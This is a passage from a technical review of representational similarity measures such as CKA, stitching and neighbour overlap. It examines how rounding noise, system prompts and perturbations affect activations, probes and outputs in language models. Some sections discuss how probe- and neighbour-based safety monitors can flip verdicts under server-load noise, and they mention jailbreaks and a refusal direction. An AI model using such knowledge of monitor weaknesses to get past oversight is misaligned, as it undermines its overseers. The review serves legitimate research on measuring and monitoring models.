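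Another way to compare representations is to feed one network's activations into another and measure how well the combination works. In model stitching, an input passes through the first layers of one trained network, then through a small trainable layer, then through the later layers of a second trained network. Only the layer in between learns anything. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, took up this method, which Lenc and Vedaldi had proposed in 2015. If r is the first network's representation and $A_{>\ell}$ is the second network after its first ℓ layers, the stitching penalty is

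$$\min_{s}\,\mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r)-\mathcal{L}(A)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the test error and s ranges over simple maps, such as linear ones. A penalty of 3 percent means that accuracy falls by 3 percentage points when r replaces the original layers. Bansal and colleagues contrast this with CKA, for which they find it hard to say what the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 means.

The stitching experiments mainly show functional similarity where CKA is low. One compared an image network trained with labels to one that learned its features without them. CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, but the stitching penalty was never above 3 percent. CKA fell as low as 0 between a network trained on 5,000 images and one trained on 25,000, but stitching layers from the second network into the first improved the first. The trainable stitching layer alone doesn't explain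 these results, because stitching in the later layers of an untrained network gave a high penalty.

They also give an example of the opposite failure, where CKA misses damage that stitching can detect. Shuffling the locations in an image layer leaves CKA at 1, but a stitching layer that works on each location separately cannot undo the shuffle.

For a perturbation within one network, the trainable layer is a drawback. In the four-input example, it would learn to flip the second unit's sign back, and the penalty would be zero. Bansal and colleagues reject plugging activations in directly because the test would fail even for two networks that differ only in the order of their units. Here the units keep their order, so that objection does not apply, and a researcher can pass the perturbed activations directly into the unchanged later layers and compare the outputs. If the outputs are wrong but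 a trainable layer repairs them, the information is still present in a form that the fixed weights cannot use.

Stitching can also overstate how similar two networks are. Smith and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks relying on different visual cues may still work well when stitched together. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg reproduced the problem in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026), using a network trained on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. That network did barely better than chance on ordinary images, yet standard stitching showed high agreement in the deep layers between it and a normally trained network.

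Their remedy accounts for which inputs produce nearly the same activations in a network. For each training photograph, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activations nearly match those for the photograph. They then train the stitching layer on these artificial images, using the second network's responses to them as the target, and test the combination on ordinary photographs. If the artificial image and the photograph do not also produce similar responses in the second network, the stitching layer learns the wrong alignment. Under this test, agreement with the pixel-trained network quickly fell to chance. The method also showed differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist small malicious changes to images, which standard stitching had missed.

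Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only image classifiers and that no independent standard of functional similarity exists to check these results against. Their results still show that any comparison on a fixed set of inputs is limited, because two networks can have matching activations on those inputs but process other inputs differently.

### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

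Two functions can agree at every tested point but respond very differently to small changes around those points. For whole-number inputs, x and x + sin(2πx) have the same values, so CKA between them is 1. At those inputs, the first function has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of about 7.3.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, measure this kind of difference. Let f be the map from an input to a layer's activations, and J its table of derivatives at one input. For a small change v,

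$$\|f(x+v)-f(x)\|^2\approx v^{\top}J^{\top}J\,v$$

They choose a family of input changes to study and average $J^{\top}J$ over the dataset within that family. This gives one sensitivity matrix for each representation, $G_X$ and $G_Y$. With a small correction that keeps the matrices invertible, their score is

$$\exp\left(-\sqrt{\tfrac1k\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\ln\mu_i)^2}\right)$$

where k is the number of independent directions in the family and $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of $G_X^{-1}G_Y$. Each eigenvalue is a ratio between the squared sensitivities of the two representations. The score is 1 if the ratios are all 1. Multiplying every activation by 1.5 makes them all 2.25 and lowers the score to 0.44, while CKA remains 1.

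However, the score does not detect either change from the four-input example. A constant shift has no effect on derivatives, and a reversed sign cancels in $J^{\top}J$. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani present the insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, since moving a group of points can lower CKA without changing how the network responds around each one. But it is a weakness when a fixed readout uses a threshold, because a shift can then change the readout's output.

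Their experiments show that sensitivity adds information but does not replace CKA. In a test of matching layers across small image networks, their score reached 93.8 percent at best, compared with 94.4 percent for linear CKA. They also tried to identify which of six areas of mouse visual cortex a recording came from by finding the most similar recording from another animal. A version of their method that accounts for neural noise was right 45.8 percent of the time, compared with 28.8 percent for CKA and 16.7 percent for chance. CKA was slightly better at identifying the depth within one area, at 48.3 percent compared with 46.6 percent for their method.

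Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani stress that the result depends on the family of input changes and that the method does not cover large or strongly nonlinear effects. The method measures how a layer responds to inputs, but judging a perturbation inside a network requires the sensitivity of the output to that layer's activations, which is the gradient in the margin condition.

### How closely similarity scores follow behaviour

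If function is the standard, we can test CKA's usefulness by comparing its scores with what networks do. The benchmark *ReSi* does this for 24 similarity measures, using 14 architectures for images, language and graphs. Two of its six tests use predictions to judge similarity. They check whether, among models that differ only in their random seeds, pairs with less similar activations also differ more in accuracy or in their outputs for individual inputs.

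The other tests base the expected similarity on how the models were designed. In three of them, researchers train groups of models on labels randomised to different degrees, on data with shortcuts that leak the answer, or with different amounts of data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples). A good measure should rate models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. The last test checks whether the measure rates nearby layers of one network as more similar than distant layers.

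CKA ranked first among the 24 measures for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. No measure did well throughout. Some results for individual models show how uneven CKA's performance was:

| Test of CKA | BERT, film reviews | ResNet-18, images |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with differences in accuracy | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Rank correlation with differences in outputs | 0.48 | 0.30 |
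| Separating models by their use of shortcuts (1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 1.00 |

CKA therefore carries information about behaviour, especially about outputs in the language model, but a correlation of 0.48 leaves much of the variation unexplained. For shortcuts in BERT, three measures based on nearest neighbours did better, at 0.64. These tests compare the last hidden layers of separately trained models, each with its own classifier, so they provide little evidence about how a fixed classifier responds when its inputs change.

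Agreement between outputs is also weak evidence of similar representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues studied models that score each possible answer by the inner product of an input vector and an answer vector, as language models do in their last layer. Earlier work had shown that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, an invertible linear map relates their input vectors, provided the vectors span the whole space. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this conclusion can fail when the probabilities are only nearly the same.

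Their construction starts with a model whose input vectors form a cluster around each answer's vector. The second model swaps the positions of several clusters and moves the answer vectors with them, so every input still lies closest to its own answer. As the answer vectors grow longer, both models give nearly all the probability to the same answer. In a simulation, lengthening these vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities from 0.89 to 0.0001. The input vectors did not change, so their mean canonical correlation between the two models stayed at about 0.001. The researchers did not compute CKA, but linear CKA cannot exceed the square of the largest canonical correlation, so it must also be near zero when all the correlations are.

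Two image classifiers trained from different seeds showed a similar rearrangement. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. Their output probabilities were not close, with a divergence of about 1.1, so the pair shows that classifiers with similar performance can have different representations more than it illustrates the theorem. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between output distributions, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, that does limit how far the representations can differ. Disagreements about unlikely answers increase this distance but hardly affect the usual divergence.

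Each model in the construction has its own answer vectors. If a perturbation swapped the clusters in a single network but left the answer vectors in place, the network would give wrong answers for every swapped cluster. The theorem therefore shows that outputs and representations need separate measurements, but the damage from such a swap depends on whether the answer vectors move with the activations.

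### The reply from average decoding

A defender of CKA can answer that it is already a functional measure, since it reflects the average agreement between linear readouts over many tasks. Harvey and Lipshutz, who showed this, also note that rotating or shifting the activations does not affect the accuracy of a newly fitted linear readout that has an intercept and the usual penalty on large weights. On this account, CKA ignores exactly the changes that leave the same information available. Penalising only the readout's weights gives CKA, while penalising only the size of its output gives a score based on CCA.

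This is a good reason to treat CKA as evidence about information that a new readout could extract. It does not protect a readout with fixed weights, because the result refits the readout for each representation and then averages over tasks. A small change to the earlier calculation shows what each step hides. If the readout keeps its original weights, $X^{\top}z$, its outputs for random targets z after the perturbation are $YX^{\top}z$ instead of $YY^{\top}z$. The normalised average agreement with the original outputs is then

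$$\frac{\langle X^{\top}X,\,X^{\top}Y\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle X^{\top}X,\,X^{\top}X\rangle\,\langle X^{\top}X,\,Y^{\top}Y\rangle}}$$

Unlike CKA, this quantity depends on which unit is which, and it can be negative. The table compares it with CKA for the four inputs. The last column shows how many outputs change for the readout whose output is "yes" when the second unit is positive.

| Change | CKA | Average agreement with fixed weights | Changed verdicts |
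|---|---|---|---|
| Both units change sign | 1 | −1 | 4 of 4 |
| Quarter turn | 1 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Second unit changes sign | 1 | 0.992 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 added to the second unit | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Second unit scrambled | 0.996 | 0.996 | 2 of 4 |
| Second unit doubled | 0.983 | 0.998 | 0 of 4 |

With the weights fixed, the comparison detects the first two changes. Reversing the second unit barely affects it, because the first unit dominates the average over tasks. Centring both matrices removes the constant shift.

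Harvey and Lipshutz suggest that researchers with a particular task in mind could use that task's target values instead of averaging over targets. If the target is the second unit's original pattern, the readouts fitted before and after scrambling have an agreement of zero, compared with the average of 0.996. Harvey and Lipshutz also give a formula for the worst case over all possible targets, but it is of little use for unscaled agreement because a constant target always gives zero when activations are centred. The worst case is therefore never above zero, even for an exact copy.

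The averaging also assumes that the target values of different inputs are uncorrelated, so two nearly identical texts are as likely to have opposite targets as matching ones. Few practical tasks are like that. Harvey and Lipshutz discuss relaxing this assumption and leave linear classifiers to future work.

A classifier can also change its decision when its score hardly changes. If two sets of scores are jointly normal, have a correlation of 0.995 and share a decision boundary at their mean, 3.2 percent of the decisions differ. This share is the angle whose cosine is 0.995, about 5.7 degrees, divided by 180. Some decisions can therefore flip even when the scores agree closely on average and the readouts have been refitted.

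### Why the invariances still suit different networks

CKA's invariances still make sense for comparing separately trained networks, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. Each network's later layers develop along with its own activations. If one network's activations are a rotated copy of the other's, its later weights can be rotated to match, and both networks can make the same decisions. A measure that penalised the rotation would lower the similarity score for a difference that has no functional effect.

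Fine-tuning can change both a layer's activations and the later weights that process them. Running the new activations through the old later layers can therefore exaggerate the functional change, because the new later layers may have adapted to those activations. A researcher can separate the two effects by running the new activations through both the old and the new later layers. If the network performs well with the new layers but not the old ones, the later layers have adapted to the changed activations.

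## Do neighbours and decisions survive when CKA stays above 0.995?

In the study behind the 0.995 figure, Khatri also tracked nearest neighbours and the decisions of fixed probes on the same models and texts. At the end of the prompt, almost all the probe decisions stayed the same and a few neighbours changed, but the model's choice of next word changed far more often than the probe decisions. Once the models began to write, the same tiny noise led to different text, and CKA fell well below 0.995.

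### Where the noise comes from

A computer rounds the result of each calculation to the nearest number its format can hold, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. For example, bfloat16 can hold 256 and 258 but not 257. If a processor rounds after every step, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because the halfway value 257 rounds down to 256 both times, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and the split depends partly on how many texts they process together. The same text can therefore produce slightly different activations in a batch of 4 than in a batch of 16. The operator of a busy service has little control over the batch size. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argues that nearly all language model services are non-deterministic mainly because server load, and so batch size, varies.

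### How Khatri compared the runs

Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on film-review sentences, text messages (some of them spam) and questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Each model processed the texts at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in float32, bfloat16 and float16, using the same software throughout. The two larger models needed a different GPU for float32, so their comparisons between float32 and the 16-bit formats reflect a change in hardware as well as precision. Comparisons between batch sizes don't have this problem.

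The study recorded activations at four depths, from the third block of layers to the last, and at four positions: the last token of the prompt and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. The models always chose the highest-scoring next token rather than sampling at random. Gemma's activations exceeded the largest number float16 can hold, so Khatri discarded those runs.

Khatri then trained 768 probes, some linear and others small neural networks, to classify the reviews as positive or negative and the messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe on one configuration and applied it to the others without changing its weights, so it was a fixed readout as described in the previous section. The counts of flipped classifications cover only last-layer probes trained on float32 activations, whereas the CKA values cover all four depths.

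### Results at the end of the prompt

Both runs have processed the same text up to the last prompt token, so any difference between them there is numerical. The table shows the effect of changing only the batch size. Each range is across models, and the float16 column covers only Llama and Qwen.

| Last prompt token, batch size changed | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Median relative change in activations (uncentred) | 0.13% to 0.17% | 0.49% to 1.3% |
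| Median CKA | 1.0000 | 0.9988 to 0.9999 |
| Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Probe verdicts flipped | 0.018% | 0.14% |
| Model's next token changed | 0.36% | 2.1% |

Float16 stores three more binary digits of each number than bfloat16, so its rounding steps are eight times finer. The activations moved about eight times less under float16. Under float32, Llama's and Qwen's activations were bit-identical for at least 99.9 percent of texts, Gemma's differed by less than one part in a million, and no verdict or token changed.

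The lowest CKA across the models, datasets and layers that Khatri tested was 0.995. Typical values were higher, with medians for each model and type of change, including format changes, ranging from 0.9988 to 1.0000.

Such high scores were almost inevitable because the activations moved so little. When the batch size changed in bfloat16, the median residual after the best rotation of one run onto the other was 1.6 percent of the centred norm. CKA ignores rotation, so the bounds derived earlier apply to that residual. With a participation ratio of 20, they guarantee a CKA of at least about 0.998.

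The participation ratios ranged from 1.0 to 183. Where the ratio is close to 1, CKA shows almost nothing about the smaller directions. Khatri also found that, among the 50 directions of largest variance, the noise was larger where the activations varied more, with a median rank correlation of 0.88. Rounding in proportion to a number's size should produce this pattern, which makes it unlikely that one of those smaller directions was destroyed while CKA stayed high.

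The bfloat16 results can serve as a noise floor for other perturbation studies. The runs at batch sizes 4 and 16 were no further apart than the runs at 4 and 8, as if each batch size added its own independent noise. A researcher who serves one of these models in bfloat16 should expect a CKA of roughly 0.999 between runs that differ only in batch size, and would need a clearly lower score to claim that a system prompt or an edit had an effect beyond this noise.

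### Why tokens changed more often than verdicts

Across all perturbations, 0.076 percent of probe verdicts at the prompt flipped. For batch-size changes in bfloat16, 0.14 percent of verdicts flipped and 2.1 percent of the model's next tokens changed. The verdicts and next tokens were both computed from activations at the same position under the same perturbation, so the same CKA score went with two rates of change that differed fifteenfold.

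Khatri attributes the gap to margins, because a change flips a decision only if it exceeds the decision's margin. The probes' task was easy: they classified 85 to 87 percent of reviews and about 98 to 99 percent of messages correctly at this position, so most texts lay far from the boundary. A language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, and the top two are often nearly tied. When "the" and "a" would both continue a sentence well, a change of 1 percent can switch which one the model picks.

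Many of the flips would not have shown up in accuracy alone. At the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 comparisons, partly because flips from wrong to right offset flips from right to wrong. By the 20th generated token, 2.76 percent of verdicts flipped, but accuracy changed by an average of only 0.31 points.

The low flip rate may not carry over to other probes. The study is a single-author preprint that covers two binary tasks, with test sets of 1,066 and 804 texts, and models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Probes for rare dangerous requests usually have to classify harder cases, and Khatri expects them to be more sensitive because their margins are smaller. Each probe was also trained with only one seed, so it is unknown whether a flip rate of 0.076 percent is large or small compared with the difference that retraining would make. Production servers may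 also use batches much larger than 16 and split the sums differently.

### What an overlap of 0.95 means

Neighbour overlap compares the ten texts closest to a given text in one run with the ten closest in the other. The Jaccard index divides the number of texts on both lists by the number on at least one. If one neighbour changes, nine texts are on both lists and eleven on at least one, so the index is 9/11, or 0.82. If two change, it is 8/12, or 0.67.

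If every change were a single swap, an average of 0.95 would therefore mean that about 27 percent of texts lost one neighbour and the rest lost none. That is fewer than 3 neighbours lost in every 100, not 5. Khatri also gives a minimum of 0.70, which corresponds to nearly two neighbours lost per text.

The closest neighbours were the least stable, with an overlap of 0.942 for the five nearest texts and 0.959 for the fifty nearest. The difference is larger than these scores suggest, because replacing one neighbour lowers overlap by 0.33 in a list of five but only 0.04 in a list of fifty. By that measure, the lists of five lost about 3.5 percent of their members and the lists of fifty about 2 percent. Khatri concludes that a monitor that classifies a text by its nearest neighbours or its cluster is more vulnerable to this noise than the probes in the study.

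### Why near-ties reorder while CKA hardly moves

The four-input example shows how neighbours can change at a high CKA. The squared distances from the first input to the other three were 4, 64 and 68. Scrambling the second unit made them 4, 68 and 64. The nearest neighbour stayed the same, but the second and third swapped places, as they did for all four inputs. Overlap for the two nearest neighbours was therefore 1/3, although CKA was 0.996. Doubling the second unit instead gave distances of 16, 64 and 80. Their order did not change, so overlap was 1 even though CKA fell further, to 0.983.

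One formula covers both cases. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, split the change in the table of squared distances, from D to D′, into two parts:

$$D'=\varphi(D)+R$$

The function φ, called a monotone link, changes every distance by one common rule that preserves their order. The residual R is whatever that rule does not explain. If the entries of R are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², then with many inputs and small changes their Proposition 3 gives

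$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\approx\big[1-\mathrm{CKA}(D,\varphi(D))\big]+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\varsigma^2}$$

where ς is the typical size of an entry of φ(D) after subtracting the row and column means, and so measures how widely the distances vary over the whole dataset.

Doubling the second unit is a link with no residual, and it changes squared distances of 4, 64 and 68 to 16, 64 and 80. No link changes neighbour overlap, because links preserve the order of distances. But Shi and colleagues show that a sufficiently distorting link can bring CKA close to zero without changing any point's neighbours, so overlap is not simply a stricter version of CKA.

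Rounding noise probably does little to bend the distances systematically, so its main effect is the residual. CKA depends on the square of the residual relative to the spread of all the distances, so a small residual barely changes it. But even a small residual can change which inputs are the ten nearest, because the gap between the distances to the tenth and eleventh is usually tiny. If inputs fill a ten-dimensional region evenly, the number within a given distance grows with the tenth power of that distance, so the eleventh neighbour's squared distance exceeds the tenth's by a factor of about $(11/10)^{2/10}$, or 2 percent. Shi and colleagues also put the typical gap at a few percent.

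If ς is 20 and the noise σ is 1, the formula gives a CKA of 0.9988. Suppose an input's tenth neighbour is at a squared distance of 40 and its eleventh is at 40.8. The noise in the difference between these squared distances has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the two neighbours change places about 29 percent of the time. These distances are invented, but they show that inputs at the edge of a neighbourhood can swap often even when CKA is 0.9988.

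The proposition's assumptions fit rounding noise only loosely. The noise shifts each input's activations rather than perturbing each distance separately, so the errors in all the distances from one input are related. Errors also tend to be smaller in short distances than in long ones. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting an overlap of 0.95.

Overlap also depends on the number of inputs. With more inputs, the ten nearest neighbours of each one are closer to it, so smaller differences in distance determine which inputs count as neighbours. Khatri computed overlap on up to 1,500 texts per dataset. The same noise could give a different overlap on 15,000 texts, so overlaps from datasets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

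### Why Gemma moved less but scored lower

In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved Gemma's activations less than Llama's (a median of 0.49 percent against 1.3 percent), yet Gemma's median CKA was lower (0.9988 against 0.9999).

Centring may explain Gemma's lower score. If all of Gemma's activations share a large constant vector, the change is small relative to the raw activations but not relative to the centred ones that CKA uses. Since 1 − CKA grows with the square of a small change, and if the noise had similar directions in both models, Gemma's score would require a change about 3.5 times Llama's, relative to the centred activations. The centred part would then have to be roughly nine times smaller relative to the raw activations in Gemma than in Llama.

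This explanation is plausible but untested. Gemma's activations were large enough to overflow float16, but that does not show that they are constant across texts. Gemma's noise could instead fall more heavily along the main directions of its activations, or a few texts could have moved a long way, which would lower CKA without affecting the median text. The medians also pool several layers and datasets. Recomputing the relative change on centred activations would test the first explanation directly. Whatever the cause, a lower CKA need not mean a larger perturbation, even under the same kind of noise.

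### When the models start to write

Once rounding changes one token, the two runs continue from different text. The table gives the results at the 20th generated token.

| 20th generated token, batch size changed | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows with a different token | 3.6% | 25% |
| Median CKA | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Verdicts flipped, all rows | 0.63% | 3.6% |
| Verdicts flipped, matching text | 0.04% | 0.28% |
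| Verdicts flipped, diverged text | 15.8% | 13.2% |

Across all perturbations, 12.9 percent of verdicts flipped where the texts had diverged, against 0.15 percent where they matched. The rate for matching texts is about twice that for matching rows at the prompt. This may be partly because Khatri checked tokens at only four positions, so some "matching" texts could have differed in between. Smaller margins may also contribute, since the probes were less accurate on later tokens.

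A simple calculation suggests that the changed text also accounts for most of the fall in CKA. Suppose a share p of rows has entirely unrelated activations in the second run, while the other rows are unchanged. Only pairs of unchanged rows still agree, so CKA is about (1 − p)². This gives 0.56 when p is 25 percent and 0.93 when p is 3.6 percent. The observed values were slightly higher, at 0.64 and 0.95, as expected if texts that diverged after the same prompt still have something in common.

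The same reasoning applies to neighbours. A row whose text is unchanged loses about a quarter of its neighbours because their texts diverged, and a row whose own text diverged loses nearly all of its neighbours. This predicts an overlap of about 0.46 under bfloat16, close to the 0.45 that Khatri found.

A CKA of 0.64 here is therefore not evidence that rounding badly distorted the model's representation of a given text. Computing CKA only on the rows with matching tokens would separate the effect of rounding from the effect of the new text. Either way, when a monitor runs on generated text, its verdict on a given prompt can still depend on how busy the server was. Khatri recommends generating text with routines that give the same result at every batch size, or passing the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before applying the probe.

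### Measures that look closer than CKA

Neighbour overlap is one of several ways to look for local changes that a single CKA score can hide. Another is to score each input separately. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, proposed pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA), which takes one input's row from each of the two centred Gram matrices and computes the cosine between them:

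$$\mathrm{PNKA}_i=\frac{\langle K_i,L_i\rangle}{\|K_i\|\,\|L_i\|}$$

CKA is a weighted sum of these scores,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_i\frac{\|K_i\|\,\|L_i\|}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}\,\mathrm{PNKA}_i$$

so inputs with long rows, usually those far from the average, count most. If all the rows have the same length, CKA is the plain average. A CKA of 0.995 would then still allow one input in 30 to score 0.85, provided that the others scored 1.

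Kolling and colleagues compared two image networks trained from different random starting weights. Such pairs typically have a CKA above 0.9, but on average about 710 of the 10,000 test images had a PNKA below 0.85. The networks disagreed most about how to classify these low-scoring images, and misclassified most of them. Because the networks were trained separately, this result doesn't measure the effect of rounding noise, but a researcher could use PNKA in the same way to find which texts a perturbation had moved.

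PNKA gives each input its own score, but that score depends on the input's similarity to every other input, and large similarities dominate the cosine. In the four-input example, scrambling the second unit leaves every input with a PNKA of 0.996, the same as CKA, although each input loses one of its two nearest neighbours.

CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel depends mostly on short distances. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* gives a rule for how narrow the kernel has to be. Gaussian CKA starts to behave like linear CKA when the bandwidth, measured in units of the median distance in the data, roughly equals the ratio of the largest distance to the median. A bandwidth well above this ratio adds almost no local information.

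In practice the kernel may need to be much narrower than that. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 image models and found that a bandwidth of 0.4 times the median distance still partly captured global structure, so it used 0.2 to measure local similarity. Scores at 0.2 needed about 30,000 images to become stable, compared with 10,000 for linear CKA, and still varied slightly more between samples.

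A narrow kernel also makes the chance baseline high again. At a bandwidth of 0.2, two inputs at the median distance have a similarity of about 0.000004, while every input has a similarity of 1 with itself. In high-dimensional data few pairs are much closer than the median, so the diagonal dominates both Gram matrices. For 1,500 inputs with normally distributed activations and 20 directions of equal variance, two unrelated sets of activations would have a CKA of about 0.996. Debiased CKA removes the diagonal, but few of the remaining pairs contribute much to the score, so the estimate is noisy. Neighbour overlap does not need this correction, because its chance baseline is below 1 percent with 1,500 inputs.

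## Does CKA track behaviour under larger perturbations?

Rounding noise moves activations by about 1 percent, so CKA can fall only slightly. System prompts, edits that erase a concept, and corrupted images or text change activations much more, so CKA varies enough to compare with the network's behaviour. In some of these studies, lower CKA goes with larger changes in behaviour, but in others the relation disappears or reverses.

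### System prompts and the share of changed layers

Usama and Chang gave 17 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 100 general queries about facts, reasoning and creative writing. Each model processed every query without a system prompt and with each of 20 prompts. The share of layers below their cut-off of 0.95 served as a measure of how deeply a prompt affects the model. In the 14 smaller models the five categories of prompt gave these averages:

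| Category | Example | Layers below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | Bullet points only | 44.5% |
| Domain | A cardiologist | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests related to violence | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% |

The share of layers that counted as changed also varied widely between models, from 3.6 percent in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8 percent in OLMo-2-7B. In all 14 smaller models, the overall percentage corresponds to a whole number of layers, which suggests that Usama and Chang averaged CKA over the prompts before applying the cut-off. If so, a large drop in CKA under the persona prompts could make a layer count as changed even if the safety prompts had not changed it.

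Each model's behavioural effect is one minus the average ROUGE-L score from comparing its answers under the different prompts. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Across the 17 models, the behavioural effect had a rank correlation of 0.761 with the share of changed layers. Leaving out the format prompts, which change the surface of the text by design, lowered the correlation to 0.645.

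The correlation has one point per model, so it shows that models with more changed layers gave more varied answers, but not which prompts or queries changed the answers of any one model. In SmolLM2-1.7B, CKA fell below the 0.95 cut-off in only one of 24 layers, yet the behavioural effect was 0.493, or 72 percent of the 0.683 measured for OLMo-2-7B, the most affected model. Part of the variation in SmolLM2-1.7B's answers probably comes from answers diverging after a single changed token, as they did in Khatri's runs.

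Some of the statistics don't match the stated sample. For the 14 smaller models, Usama and Chang report a correlation of 0.745 with a p-value of 0.009, but that p-value fits 11 models. With 14, it would be about 0.002. They also report no significant correlation between prompt length and the share of changed layers, but the p-value fits only five data points, presumably one per category. A better argument against length as the explanation is that the safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and the persona prompts 13.8.

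### Where the cut-off of 0.95 comes from

Usama and Chang justify the cut-off with a split-half comparison under identical prompts, in which CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They place 0.95 about 300 standard deviations below this average. The correct figure is

$$\frac{0.997-0.95}{0.003}\approx16$$

If 0.003 is the standard deviation for single queries, an average over 100 queries would vary a tenth as much, but the margin would still be only 157 standard deviations. A margin of 16 standard deviations would be comfortable if the comparison measured the right kind of variation.

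This is unclear because Usama and Chang do not explain what they split. Comparing one half of the tokens with the other half would be meaningless, because the rows would not match. Comparing two halves of the units would measure how much the units duplicate one another. Repeating the same run would give a score of 1, apart from rounding error. None of these comparisons would show how far CKA falls after an unimportant change to the prompt.

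The minimal prompts are a more useful baseline. One of the four is an empty string, and if it changed no layers, the other three changed 6.5 percent of layers on average. That is close to the 7.3 percent for safety prompts, and Usama and Chang found no significant difference between the two categories. Even bland instructions can therefore push some layers below a CKA of 0.95.

Short queries could also inflate the scores, because each row is one token. With only two tokens, CKA is always 1, because centring turns the two rows into exact opposites in both runs. Usama and Chang use the ordinary estimator and give no token counts, so the size of the inflation is unknown. The inflation probably makes them undercount changed layers.

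Every prompt is tested with the same queries, so this is unlikely to explain why persona prompts change more layers than safety prompts. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because models split the same query into different numbers of tokens and have different participation ratios.

### Why similar profiles do not show the same computation

Three of the safety prompts restrict the model, and a fourth removes all restrictions. Usama and Chang plotted CKA layer by layer for both kinds of prompt, and the two profiles had an average correlation of 0.997. They conclude that the opposite instructions engage nearly identical computational pathways.

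That conclusion doesn't follow, because each profile measures only how far a prompt moves the activations from the run without a prompt. For small changes, 1 − CKA depends on the square of the change, so a perturbation and its exact opposite have nearly the same score.

In the four-input example, the second unit's original values are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Suppose one prompt changes them to 2, −2, 0 and 0, and another to 0, 0, 2 and −2. The two changes are equal and opposite, and CKA with the original is 0.994 in both cases. But a readout that outputs yes when the second unit exceeds 1 will do so only for the first input under the first prompt, and only for the third input under the second.

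The two prompted runs have a CKA of 0.985 with each other, lower than either has with the original. More generally, two runs that each have a CKA of 0.95 with the same baseline can have a CKA as low as 0.805 with each other.

Another weakness of the correlation between profiles is that it compares their shapes and ignores their overall levels, so one prompt could lower CKA ten times as much as another and their profiles could still correlate perfectly. If a model's last layers respond most to any added text, even unrelated prompts would have similar profiles. Correlating the restrictive prompt's profile with the French chef prompt's, for example, would test this.

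### What a probe can read when CKA stays high

Usama and Chang also trained a probe at each layer to identify the category of the system prompt. The probes averaged 97.8 percent accuracy and never fell below 85 percent, compared with 21 percent for guessing. At the same layers, CKA ranged from 0.88 to 1. They infer that the model encodes every instruction but reorganises its computation only in some layers, and that it does not deeply act on safety instructions.

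Another possible explanation is that the probe's input is the difference between the activations with and without the system prompt, so the probe can use a constant shift across a query's tokens, which does not affect CKA.

This possibility is especially relevant to safety. Usama and Chang cite a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends on a single direction in activation space. If a safety prompt moved all tokens equally along that direction, we could infer little from the high CKA about how deeply the instruction works.

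Usama and Chang checked their metric against Procrustes distance and report a correlation of 0.99 with CKA. Procrustes analysis normally centres the activations too, so this agreement cannot rule out a shift shared across inputs. Cosine similarity between the flattened activations correlated at only 0.03 with CKA. They treat it as a negative control, but it could also disagree with CKA because it responds to shifts.

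The probe's accuracy doesn't establish that the model represents the categories either. The data contain only 19 prompts, each paired with all 100 queries. Unless the cross-validation held out whole prompts, the probe could have learned to recognise individual prompts. Testing it on new prompts from the same categories would show whether it did.

The choice of queries also limits the conclusion about safety. A persona applies to almost every answer, but an instruction to refuse violent requests should have little effect on the answer to an ordinary question. Usama and Chang use the small effect of safety prompts to explain why jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's restrictions, succeed against them. Testing that explanation requires giving the model harmful requests and counting how often it refuses.

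### Replacing activations in the changed layers

Activation patching gives more direct evidence that the layers with low CKA affect behaviour. The researcher runs the model with the system prompt but replaces the activations at chosen layers with those from a run without the prompt. If the output changes, the replaced activations contributed to the original output.

Usama and Chang patched the five layers with the lowest CKA and, separately, the five with the highest. They used ten requests for Python code and measured how much the patch changed the fraction of output lines that looked like code. A model passed if patching the low-CKA layers had an effect more than 0.01 larger than patching the high-CKA layers. Of the 17 models, only SmolLM2 failed. In the three largest models, the effect was above 0.42 for the low-CKA layers and below 0.03 for the high-CKA layers.

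These results are evidence that the low-CKA layers causally affect how the models format code. They are weaker evidence that low CKA indicates a layer's importance to formatting. The layers with the lowest CKA probably also differ most between the two runs, so patching them changes the activations more.

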